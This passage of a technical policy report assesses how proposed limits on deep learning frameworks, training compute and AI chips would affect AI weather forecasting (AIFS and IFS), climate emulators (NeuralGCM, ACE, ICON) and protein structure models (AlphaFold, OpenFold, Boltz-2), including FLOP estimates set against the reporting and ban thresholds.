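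Physics-based and AI forecasts can also be combined. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) uses IFS to calculate the fine detail while steering its large-scale patterns towards those of an AIFS ensemble. The combination consistently did better than either system on 10-metre wind, but the AIFS ensemble alone remained well ahead of both IFS and the combination on 2-metre temperature. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), a companion experiment with single forecasts, found that the combined system improved on IFS for most variables and kept sharper gradients than AIFS. Losing AIFS would therefore also remove a way to improve physics-based forecasts.

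ECMWF introduced AIFS v2 on 12 May 2026, the same day as a major IFS upgrade, Cycle 50r1. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that its wave height errors are about 10 per cent lower than those of the upgraded IFS, and its snow cover is closer to observations. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, Hahner and Zampieri (2026) found a gain of about a day over physics-based models for nearly all the marine variables they tested.

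Other results for v2 were weaker. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) compared the new system with the previous one over January to March 2026, starting each from its own IFS version. Most scores improved over the first five days of the forecast, but errors in Arctic temperature at 2 metres grew by as much as 30 per cent when measured against the IFS analysis. They attribute this to the upgrade's new treatment of snow on sea ice, which AIFS had not fully learnt. When measured against observations, the AIFS ensemble still generally forecast Arctic temperature better than IFS did.

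### What a forecast costs to run

In ECMWF's production, one IFS forecast runs on 50 supercomputer nodes (individual servers) for 60 to 80 minutes, while one AIFS forecast runs on a single GPU for 1 minute 40 seconds (Quintino, 2026, *An End-to-End AI Stack for Weather and Climate*). ECMWF makes 51 forecasts at a time, so an ensemble takes 2,550 nodes with IFS and 51 GPUs with AIFS. A single GPU could run all 51 AIFS forecasts one after another in 85 minutes.

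AIFS forecasts are less detailed than IFS forecasts, however. AIFS calculates the weather about every 31 km, compared with about every 9 km for IFS, and gives results only every six hours, on 13 or 14 atmospheric levels. IFS uses 1,800 to 2,400 times as many node-minutes as AIFS uses GPU-minutes, or 150 to 200 times as many after adjusting for its twelve times larger number of grid points. Because a node and a GPU are not equal units, energy is a better comparison. Abellan (2025) reports in *Simplifying AI for weather forecasting with the European Weather Cloud* that the AIFS ensemble uses up to 1,000 times less energy than physics-based models, without correcting for resolution.

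Low running costs matter most to countries without a supercomputer. ECMWF's Forecast-in-a-Box packages an AI model with all the software it needs, so that a weather service can produce its own forecasts on a local machine. According to Abellan, a pilot project in Malawi, supported by the World Meteorological Organization, is exploring the use of Forecast-in-a-Box for local forecasting.

### Other AI weather models

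Google DeepMind's models use JAX instead of PyTorch. GraphCast (December 2022) is a graph network that makes single forecasts, and GenCast (a year later) makes ensembles. Chantry (2026), in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*, lists both among the models that established the field and quotes DeepMind's claim that GenCast outperformed ECMWF's ensemble, the leading operational one. Lang and colleagues found a much smaller difference in skill between AIFS and GraphCast than between AIFS and IFS. That models built on different frameworks have similar skill suggests that the gain comes mainly from the training data and the method, so a service that lost only one framework could in principle rebuild on the other.

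The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now runs two AI systems, AIGFS for single forecasts and AIGEFS for ensembles. NOAA developed AIGFS by adapting Google's GraphCast to its own data, so the American service depends on Google's software, while the European one depends on PyTorch. Google's newer model is WeatherNext 3. RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports Google's claims that the model produces hourly forecasts at a resolution of up to 5 km and outperformed the American and European systems in Google's own tests.

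Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from November 2022, is also a transformer. It does not forecast rainfall. Huawei released it in the ONNX exchange format, so users can run it without PyTorch or JAX.

The Norwegian Meteorological Institute built its regional model, Bris, with Anemoi and trained it on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with AMD chips. Because Anemoi is built on PyTorch, weather services can train on hardware from more than one supplier. Germany's weather service also used Anemoi for its operational model, AICON. According to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, 17 national services are developing such models with ECMWF. A restriction that covered PyTorch would affect all of them.

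### IFS as the fallback

If AIFS stopped tomorrow, ECMWF would still have a complete global forecast from IFS, its physics-based model, which runs on ordinary processors. National services have used IFS output for decades. Since 20 October 2026, anyone has been able to download its forecasts free on a grid of about 9 km instead of 25 km, according to Newsbomb's *Νέα εποχή για τις μετεωρολογικές προγνώσεις* (2026). Britain's Met Office also uses AI as a complement to the physics-based approach, which "remains the foundation" of its forecasts and severe weather warnings (*Exploring future forecasting*).

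AIFS, however, could not continue without IFS. Every AIFS forecast starts from an analysis that IFS produces using 4D-Var, a method that adjusts a recent short forecast until it fits the latest observations from satellites, aircraft and weather stations. In its 2026 presentation, ECMWF called this a "hard dependency". IFS also produced the historical data used to train AIFS, and it will produce the next generation of training data, ERA6. ECMWF expects to publish the first part of ERA6 towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

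Because of this dependence, improving IFS can make AIFS worse. In early 2025 AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) traced partly to a change in the soil moisture values that a new IFS version supplied. ECMWF released a corrected AIFS that August. Before the 2026 upgrade, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, ran six models from both the old and the new IFS analysis over two months. IFS improved with the new analysis, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS v1.1 got worse. Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet barely changed. The three that got worse had all been fine-tuned on recent analyses, which improves forecasts but ties a model to the version of IFS it was tuned on. Clare and colleagues report that errors in 2-metre temperature rose by up to 20 per cent in the old AIFS. Only retraining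 on data from the new IFS restored its skill.

ECMWF is trying to remove the dependence on the IFS analysis. In November 2026 it described a prototype, AI-DOP, that forecasts directly from observations (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). So far AI-DOP uses only a limited part of the available observations. If such a system matured and governments then let IFS decline to save money, IFS would no longer be available as a fallback. For now ECMWF continues to develop both IFS and AI-DOP, partly because stand-alone AI systems have not yet been proven in daily operation.

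### What the four forms of restriction would do

Under a full ban, ECMWF would have to stop AIFS, fall back on IFS, and drop its plans for hybrid forecasts. Its users would lose roughly 12 to 24 hours of lead time on many medium-range forecasts, about as much as was gained over the past decade, though forecasts of wind and heavy rain would worsen less. A determined engineering team could rewrite a finished AIFS in ordinary code, but they could not retrain it without automatic differentiation. After the next IFS upgrade, ECMWF would have to either keep the old IFS analysis running just for AIFS or let AIFS get worse. Malawi's forecasters could still download IFS output, but would lose the option of producing their own forecasts with an AI model.

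A version freeze would do little harm at first. AIFS v2 runs on existing software, and ECMWF could go on retraining it with the last permitted release of PyTorch, which takes a few days of computing per version. Problems would start when the hardware changed. ECMWF has tied its next major IFS upgrade to a new supercomputer, and a frozen PyTorch might not support that machine's chips. A few old GPUs could run the forecasts for years, but training needs dozens of working chips, so AIFS could keep up with IFS only until the old ones wore out. A freeze that also barred new training of existing models would be much worse, because AIFS would lose skill at the first IFS upgrade that significantly changed AIFS's starting conditions.

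ECMWF and the national weather services would be among the easiest bodies to license because they serve the public and have a long record of supervised computing. Licensing would be a greater burden for users outside these bodies. ECMWF's *Anemoi* (2026) lists research institutes and small companies among the toolkit's users, and ECMWF publishes the finished models and a training-ready version of ERA5 for anyone to use. Each of these users would need a licence or have to work through a licence holder. ECMWF also relies on this openness, because it built AIFS on ideas from GraphCast and from an earlier model by a single researcher, Ryan Keisler.

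Under limits on training and chips, the current AIFS would stay legal, but ECMWF would face more paperwork and inspections. Every machine it uses for training would count as a covered cluster, and the ensemble and high-resolution versions would probably need advance reports. The November 2025 paper would let inspectors refuse to approve training runs above 10²² FLOP, which could delay an AIFS version that ECMWF needs on the same day as an IFS upgrade. Daily forecasts would be at less risk of disruption, because eight GPUs could run the whole 51-member ensemble in about 12 minutes and would stay under the cluster limit.

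Chip limits pose a larger risk to IFS than to AIFS, although IFS contains none of the technology the limits are meant to restrict. If an agency applied the web draft's cluster rules to ECMWF's supercomputer and slowed the connections between processors, AIFS would run as before on its single GPU. An IFS forecast spread over 50 nodes, however, might arrive too late to be useful, and AIFS would then have no starting data. An explicit exemption for weather services' supercomputers would prevent this without much weakening the treaty, provided that inspectors could still check the machines for AI training.

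## Climate modelling with learned and hybrid models

A weather forecast has to put next week's storms in the right places, while a climate simulation only has to produce realistic storms, rainfall and warming on average, but for decades. A 15-day AIFS forecast takes 60 six-hour steps, and a 40-year simulation with the same step takes about 58,000. If each step added 0.001 °C of spurious warming and nothing counteracted it, the forecast would end 0.06 °C too warm and the simulation 58 °C too warm. Climate modellers therefore check that a run is stable, meaning it finishes without producing absurd values, and that it does not slowly drift.

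Climate scientists also want to study conditions that nobody has observed. ERA5 contains no year in which the oceans were 2 °C warmer than they are now. A conventional model can simulate such a world because the laws of motion still hold there, although its approximate formulas for clouds may not. A neural network trained only on past weather has much less basis for simulating it.

Climate models differ in whether and how they depend on deep learning frameworks. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, places neural networks inside a physics solver. ACE, from the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) in Seattle, replaces the solver with a neural network. ICON, a German-led conventional model, runs on the same kind of chips without a deep learning framework.

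### NeuralGCM and derivatives through a physics solver

Conventional climate models have a dynamical core, which solves the equations for air movement on a grid. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers add formulas for their average effect and tune these by hand. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, kept the core and replaced the formulas with a neural network. For each vertical column of air, the network takes in values such as temperature, humidity, wind and sunlight, and estimates how fast the unresolved processes are changing them. The core adds these rates to its own. In the coarsest version, which has a 2.8-degree grid (about 300 km), the core advances 12 minutes at a time and the network updates its rates once an hour.

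Training starts from a past state of the atmosphere, runs the whole model forward and compares the resulting weather with ERA5. The runs get longer as training proceeds, reaching three simulated days, or 360 solver steps, for the coarsest version. As in the cooling tea example, the framework differentiates through all of those steps, but here the unknowns are the network's parameters.

Let x be the state of the atmosphere, S(x) the result of one solver step, and N(x, w) the network's contribution, which depends on a parameter w. Two steps then give

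x₁ = S(x₀) + N(x₀, w)

x₂ = S(x₁) + N(x₁, w)

A change in w affects x₂ directly, through the second use of the network, and indirectly, because it has already changed x₁. By the chain rule,

dx₂/dw = ∂N/∂w + (S′(x₁) + N′(x₁)) × dx₁/dw

where S′ and N′ are derivatives with respect to the state. S′ is the derivative of the physics code. Suppose the solver retains 90 per cent of any disturbance at each step, so that S′ = 0.9, and the network simply adds w each time. Raising w by 1 then raises x₁ by 1, x₂ by 1.9 and the state after 360 steps by almost exactly 10. A calculation that left out the solver's derivative would put the last figure at 1. In the real model, S′ links every variable at every grid point to many others and changes with the weather. JAX can compute its effect automatically because Kochkov and colleagues wrote the dynamical core in JAX.

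Earlier groups avoided this problem by training a network separately and then inserting it into an existing climate model, but the combined models were often unstable or drifted. Kochkov and colleagues also trained versions of their model on shorter forecasts. The version trained on forecasts of up to 12 hours was less accurate and much less stable than the three-day version, and the one trained on one-hour forecasts became unstable within days. The model therefore has to be trained with derivatives taken through long stretches of physics.

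*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) kept NeuralGCM's parameters fixed and used derivatives with respect to the starting weather to search for small changes that would lead to an extreme heatwave.

Removing JAX from NeuralGCM would mean rewriting the physics solver as well as the neural network. The solver has only 8,609 lines of code, compared with 376,578 for the atmospheric model used by the US weather service, so a small team could probably rewrite it to run already trained versions of the model. Retraining would be harder, because the team would also have to write the solver's derivatives by hand. Weather centres have done this for 4D-Var, but every later change to the solver would need a matching change to the derivative code.

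### ACE, an emulator without a solver

ACE is a neural network written in PyTorch. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with about 450 million parameters that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead on a one-degree grid with eight layers. A correction keeps the total mass of dry air constant and balances the moisture budget, but the model contains no equations of motion.

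McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, cut ACE to 46 million parameters and lengthened its step to a day. They trained it mostly on single steps and finished with runs of three steps, without passing derivatives between steps. In the older model, faint bands had appeared in the humidity when derivatives passed between two steps. Training ACE this way requires automatic differentiation only within each step. As with AIFS, engineers could rewrite a finished ACE in ordinary code but would still need a framework to retrain it.

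Training the new version took 193 hours of H100 time, compared with 914 for ACE2. On one H100, the new version can simulate 4,417 years per day, or a century in about 33 minutes. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that even ACE2 ran about 130 times faster than a physics-based model of similar resolution and used about 700 times less energy per simulated year, an estimate based on the hardware's rated power.

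### Tests over decades and in warmer climates

In the 2023 tests, Kochkov and colleagues started 37 40-year simulations with the coarsest version of NeuralGCM, and 22 finished. All 22 reproduced the observed warming trend and had smaller regional temperature errors than 22 conventional models. ACE2.5 is more stable. McGibbon and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points, and all four versions completed 1,000 simulated years without noticeable drift. But those runs repeated the same average year of ocean temperatures, so they test the model's stability but not its response to climate change.

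*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models under common rules. Developers could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then had to simulate 1979 to 2024 five times with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. Most of the AI models came closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model from NOAA, but the comparison favours the AI models because they trained on ERA5. The GFDL-CM4 run also ended in 2014, so it doesn't cover the test decade of 2015 to 2024. NeuralGCM reproduced that decade's faster warming well, while a version of ACE underestimated it.

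The rules barred carbon dioxide as an input because a network can infer the date from its steady rise. ACE2.5 does take carbon dioxide as an input. To check for a related problem, McGibbon and colleagues held it at its 1940 level while the oceans warmed as observed. The simulated warming from 1980 to 2019 fell to about half the real trend. Warmer seas should have heated the land anyway, so the researchers concluded that the network was using carbon dioxide as a shortcut.

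Supplying observed ocean temperatures also makes these tests easier, because those temperatures already include much of the warming. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) joined ACE2 to a physics-based ocean model that calculates its own temperatures. The combined model ran stably for at least a century, but in historical simulations the sea surface cooled unrealistically after 1980, apparently because ACE2 exaggerated a decline in the sunlight reaching the surface. El Niño events were also too weak.

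These models perform poorly when the oceans are much warmer. Kochkov and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 1, 2 and 4 °C in 34-year NeuralGCM simulations. At 1 and 2 °C the pattern of warming broadly resembled that of a physics-based model, but at 4 °C it was unrealistic, and half of the eight runs failed. Even with 1 °C of ocean warming, the simulated temperature had drifted by about 0.25 °C by the end. In the 2026 comparison, the AI models disagreed with one another when the oceans were 2 or 4 °C warmer than observed.

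One remedy is to train on simulations of warmer worlds. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) trained an emulator on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model, with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, and tested it mainly at levels not in the training data. But the emulator learns about hotter climates from SHiELD, so this kind of emulator needs a conventional model, much as AIFS needs IFS.

### ICON on graphics processors

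ICON is written mostly in Fortran, a language scientists have used since the 1950s. To run the atmosphere and land models on GPUs, its developers added OpenACC directives, which tell a compiler what to run there. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, also rewrote one large kernel with DaCe, a tool that separates scientific code from chip-specific optimisation. They made the land model 8 to 10 times faster with CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of small kernels and replays it with little delay.

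ICON simulated the atmosphere, ocean, land, vegetation and carbon cycle at a grid spacing of 1.25 km on 20,480 GH200 chips of the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. It simulated 145.7 days per day of computing, so a 30-year run would take about 75 days. The table compares this with the learned models.

| Model | Grid spacing | What it simulates | Chips | Simulated years per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
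| NeuralGCM, coarse | About 300 km | Atmosphere | 1 TPU core | 960 |
| NeuralGCM, medium | About 150 km | Atmosphere | 1 TPU core | 190 |
| ACE2.5 | About 110 km | Atmosphere | 1 H100 | 4,417 |
| ICON, 10 km | 10 km | Atmosphere and ocean | About 160 GH200 | 2.2 |
| ICON, 1.25 km | 1.25 km | Atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon | 20,480 GH200 | 0.4 |

ACE cannot replace ICON at 1.25 km resolution, because it can't show individual thunderstorms or calculate how the ocean takes up carbon. But ICON needs too much computing at that resolution to simulate thousands of years.

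Conventional models do not all depend on NVIDIA. The American model SCREAM runs on AMD GPUs, and Japan's NICAM runs on the ordinary processors of the Fugaku supercomputer. ICON can also run on ordinary processors, but in a test of the 10 km version, Klocke and colleagues found that matching the speed of GPUs this way took 4.4 times as much power.

### What each restriction would do to the three models

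| Restriction | NeuralGCM | ACE | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Stops until someone rewrites the solver; retraining also needs handwritten derivatives | Stops until someone rewrites the network; no practical way to retrain | Continues, unless the ban includes CUDA |
| Version freeze | Continues on chips that the last JAX release supports | Continues on chips that the last PyTorch release supports | Continues, but may lose support for new chips if CUDA is frozen |
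| Licensed use | Google and every outside user need a licence | Ai2 and every outside user need a licence | No framework licence needed |
| Training and chip limits | Climate versions stay below the limits | Stays below the limits | Large runs need a monitored site and could slow down |

How a full ban would affect ICON depends on whether lawmakers count kernel libraries and compilers as part of a framework. If they did, ICON could return to ordinary processors but would use much more energy. Neither learned model has such a fallback ready. A ban on them would be hard to enforce, though, because their code and trained parameters are already public. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), for example, links to a downloadable ACE model with sample data.

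A version freeze would hurt climate emulators more slowly than it would hurt AIFS, because emulators don't have to keep up with regular changes in a forecasting system. Researchers could still use existing frameworks to address many of the emulators' known faults by improving training data, loss functions and links to ocean models, unless the freeze also barred new training.

Licensing would be awkward for NeuralGCM because its developers work for Google, which also builds frontier AI. A regulator would have to approve one research team while restricting others in the same company. University users would need approval too, including Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025), who used NeuralGCM for seasonal cyclone prediction in *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*.

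MIRI's proposed limits would hardly affect the learned climate models. ACE2.5 was trained on eight H100s, half the number the web draft allows outside monitored sites, and used at most 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the reporting threshold. The medium NeuralGCM took a week to train on 16 TPUs, equivalent to four or five H100s. At a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second per chip, that is at most 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Only NeuralGCM's finer weather versions would be covered by the rules. The 0.7-degree version took three weeks on 256 TPUs, or up to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

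ICON's largest run used more than 1,000 times as many chips as the cluster limit allows. The run involved no training, so the FLOP thresholds would not apply, but inspectors would have to monitor the machine. Slower connections between chips would slow ICON's ocean solver in particular, because it spends most of its time exchanging data across the whole machine. Klocke and colleagues estimate that a 40 km version could use about ten GH200 chips effectively and simulate nearly nine years per day. That version would fit under the web draft's limit, but its grid would be too coarse to keep the detail that justified moving to GPUs.

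MIRI's restrictions on designing faster AI chips would also slow ICON's development. Klocke and colleagues estimate that simulations of several decades start to become practical at about 300 simulated days per day, twice the speed ICON reached at 1.25 km. Without faster chips, doubling that speed would require better code or a larger machine. Ai2 could keep training emulators on a handful of GPUs, but the simulations of warmer climates used to train them would still have to come from conventional models, many of which run on machines that the chip rules cover.

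## Protein structure prediction with AlphaFold and its open successors

A weather service that lost its neural networks could return to physics-based forecasts, but biologists have no comparable program for predicting a protein's shape. Simulating the physics of folding has proved impractical even for moderate-sized proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The main alternative is laboratory work, which takes months to years for each protein.

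A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA, so they know billions of sequences. But by 2021 laboratories had found the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins. Structure prediction means calculating the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence.

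AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was the first program to predict protein structures reliably. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest held every two years that tests programs on newly solved structures that have not yet been published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone, ignoring the worst-fitting 5 per cent, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

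### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold first searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. The search runs on ordinary processors and needs no deep learning framework. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose position 20 usually carries a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but in the few species where position 20 is negative, position 75 is positive. The two positions probably touch, because changing only one of them would have broken the attraction. Accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 add little.

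The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tensors, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. A chain of 384 amino acids has 147,456 such pairs. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks passes information back and forth between the two tensors, partly by attention.

The blocks also push the pair entries towards describing a geometrically possible shape. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. Each block therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. With 384 amino acids, each update covers about 57 million triangles, and doubling the length of the chain multiplies that number by eight.

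The structure module then turns the pair entries into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece with its own position and rotation, places all the pieces at the same point, and moves them in several rounds. Neighboring pieces don't have to stay connected during these moves, so every part of the protein can adjust at once. The program feeds the result back through the whole network three more times. Finally, a conventional physics program shifts atoms that overlap, which makes the structure more chemically plausible but no more accurate. AlphaFold also estimates the error for each amino acid, so biologists can tell which parts of a prediction to trust.

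During training, automatic differentiation carries the error in the final coordinates back through the structure module and the Evoformer blocks. DeepMind trained one model on laboratory structures, used it to predict about 356,000 more, and then trained a second model from scratch on a mix of laboratory structures and confident predictions.

Jumper and colleagues report building AlphaFold's network with TensorFlow and Sonnet, a Google add-on to TensorFlow, but the code they released uses JAX. The released code runs notably faster than the version entered in the CASP14 contest because it uses the XLA compiler. It relies on JAX for tensors, kernels and compilation, and training would also require automatic differentiation. On one NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017, predicting the structure of a chain of 256 amino acids takes about 36 seconds, and a chain of 2,500 takes about two hours.

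### How AlphaFold 3 changed the output stage

AlphaFold 2's structure module was designed for amino acids, so it could not place a drug molecule or a strand of DNA. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and metal ions. AlphaFold 3 still has 48 blocks that refine a table of pairs, but it uses the sequence alignment much less and replaces the structure module with a diffusion module.

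Diffusion is also the method behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the true coordinates of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the originals. It learns local chemistry, such as bond angles, from examples with a little noise, and the overall arrangement from examples with a lot. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes noise step by step. Because the program works on individual atoms, the same code handles any molecule.

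Abramson and colleagues tested how well AlphaFold 3 predicts where drug-like molecules bind to proteins, using PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures released in 2021 or later. They counted a prediction as correct if the molecule lay within 2 ångströms of its true position. To keep the test fair, they trained a separate model only on structures released before October 2019. AlphaFold 3 did much better than docking programs, the conventional tools for this task, even though the docking programs had the protein's solved structure and AlphaFold 3 had only its sequence.

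The new output stage also introduced faults. It sometimes produces an ordered structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding predictions from an older AlphaFold to the training data. In 4.4 per cent of the PoseBusters cases, it got the handedness of a molecule wrong even though the input was correct. For antibodies, accuracy kept improving up to 1,000 separate runs per target, so the best results need far more computing than a single prediction.

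### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 in PyTorch

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's parameters and the code for running it, but not the training code or all of the training data. Outside researchers could predict structures but not easily retrain the model for a new task. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system in PyTorch, including the training code. Their work provides measurements from porting a scientific model from JAX to PyTorch.

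The OpenFold paper has 34 authors, ten of whom worked at NVIDIA or Microsoft. The author count is a poor measure of labour, because some may have contributed only briefly. OpenFold was still training during much of the 2022 round of CASP, so it was finished at least about a year after AlphaFold 2 was published in July 2021. Training took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 A100 chips, or about seven weeks if all the chips ran continuously.

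OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2, was almost exactly as accurate as the original. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well local distances match the real protein, OpenFold averaged 0.911 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.913 on nearly 200 recent structures. *OpenProteinSet* reports a second test, on 90 protein domains from the 2022 structure prediction contest, in which OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The two programs do the same mathematics, so parameters trained in one also work in the other, and OpenFold includes a script to convert them.

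The first version of OpenFold, written in PyTorch, often ran out of memory while using as little as 40 per cent of the chips' memory. The team ran PyTorch without a compiler, so OpenFold lacked the memory and time savings that JAX's compiler provides. They rewrote many operations to reuse memory and wrote their own CUDA kernels for attention, which used about a fifth as much memory as the standard PyTorch code. OpenFold then made predictions up to four times as fast as AlphaFold 2 and could handle chains of more than 4,000 amino acids on one A100, whereas AlphaFold 2 crashed on a single chip beyond about 2,500.

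Some training runs also stalled at a low accuracy for thousands of steps. Ahdritz and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was a bug in their code or a property of AlphaFold's method. They fixed the problem by changing how the training loss limits large errors, and all 15 later runs converged. Other teams porting a model they did not write could easily face the same uncertainty.

Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 from nothing would probably take more work than OpenFold did. OpenFold's developers could check their code against a working original because they had DeepMind's parameters. They also used AlphaFold 2 itself to predict the roughly 270,000 extra structures in their training set, which saved them a full training run. Under a full ban on frameworks, nobody could legally repeat this work, because the replacement framework would be banned too. If only one framework disappeared, OpenFold's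 results suggest that a well-supported team could rebuild a model of this size without losing accuracy.

### Boltz-2, OpenFold3 and other open models

Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 has taken longer. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reported that academics and non-profits could run AlphaFold 3 but had no access to its training code, so open projects had to write their own. OpenFold3, which NVIDIA's *openfold3* page describes as a PyTorch re-implementation, first appeared as a preview. OpenFold said the preview was the only model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, but still listed full parity as future work. In March 2026, nearly two years after the AlphaFold 3 paper, the OpenFold Consortium released OpenFold3's training data along with its parameters and code, and claimed competitive results on most types of molecule. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* introduces another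 open model, RosettaFold-3, and claims only that it narrows the gap to AlphaFold 3.

Boltz-2, a PyTorch model from a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was put through a more demanding test. In *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) trained the model on laboratory structures from before June 2023 and tested it on structures submitted in 2024 and 2025 that differed significantly from anything in the training sets of the compared models. Otherwise, a network can score well on a new structure by copying a close relative it has already seen. Boltz-2 matched or slightly beat its predecessor, Boltz-1, and did better than two other models that companies may use freely. It did slightly worse than AlphaFold 3, with a clearer gap on antibodies.

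Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, which drug developers need to know. The most accurate computer method for this simulates the movement of atoms, which is too slow for screening many candidates. Passaro and colleagues report that Boltz-2 approaches the accuracy of such simulations on several benchmarks, including one with 876 measurements, and uses less than a thousandth of the computing. They evaluated their own model, and they checked the new molecules it helped find for one drug target with more simulations, not laboratory experiments.

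They also describe an outside competition to predict how drug candidates sit in two coronavirus proteins. The organisers supplied 770 structures of similar molecules for training. The top six entries were all versions of Boltz-1 or AlphaFold 3 that the entrants had trained further, which they could not have done with only a right to run finished models.

### Training compute and the thresholds

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores, or 64 chips, for about 11 days. Each chip has a top speed of 123 trillion operations per second, so one training run used at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. The 64 chips together are only about as fast as eight H100s. But DeepMind trained the system twice, first to make extra training data and then to produce the final model. If an agency counted both as one run, the upper bound would be 1.5 × 10²² FLOP,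 and DeepMind might have had to report it.

The same calculation for OpenFold gives up to 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than seven times the figure for one AlphaFold 2 training run, although both runs processed roughly the same number of examples. OpenFold's figure is probably higher because its chips spent much of their time below top speed. A rule that counted actual operations might therefore treat OpenFold like AlphaFold 2, while a rule based on chips and hours would put it well above the reporting threshold.

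NVIDIA later optimised OpenFold and trained it to nearly the same accuracy in 12.4 hours on 1,056 H100s, 66 times MIRI's limit of 16. Within that limit, the same training would take about 34 days, and possibly less, since small clusters lose less time exchanging data. The delay would matter most to scientists who need to try many versions. Shorter training runs could avoid part of it, because in OpenFold's own experiments the model reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy after 3 per cent of the training.

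| Training run | Chips and time | FLOP | Under MIRI's web draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold, further training by one research group | 4 A100s, 12 days | Up to 1.3 × 10²¹ | No report |
| AlphaFold 2, one training | 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | Up to 7.5 × 10²¹ | No report |
| OpenFold, optimised by NVIDIA | 1,056 H100s, 12.4 hours | Up to 4.7 × 10²² | Report and monitored site |
| OpenFold, original | 44 A100s, about 7 weeks | Up to 5.6 × 10²² | Report |
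| ESM3, largest version | Developer's total | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempted |
| Evo 2, largest version | Estimate from size and data | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempted |

The first row comes from *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures*, which added a physics term to OpenFold's training loss. The group had only four A100s for each model and could not match OpenFold's original cluster. MIRI's limits would not affect a group like this.

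The models in the last two rows, ESM3 from the company EvolutionaryScale and Evo 2, train on protein and DNA sequences respectively, much as a language model trains on text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, found that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. If the largest are near 10²⁴ FLOP, as ESM3 is, then the largest specialised models are probably near 10²³, and AlphaFold 3 and its open counterparts would at most have to be reported.

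*Foundation models in plant molecular biology* reports that Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter for each letter or word, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Multiplying 6 by 4 × 10¹⁰ and by 9.3 × 10¹² gives a total of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule was made for transformers, and Evo 2 combines attention with another type of layer, so this estimate could be off. Evo 2 would fall below the ban only if the estimate were more than twice the true figure.

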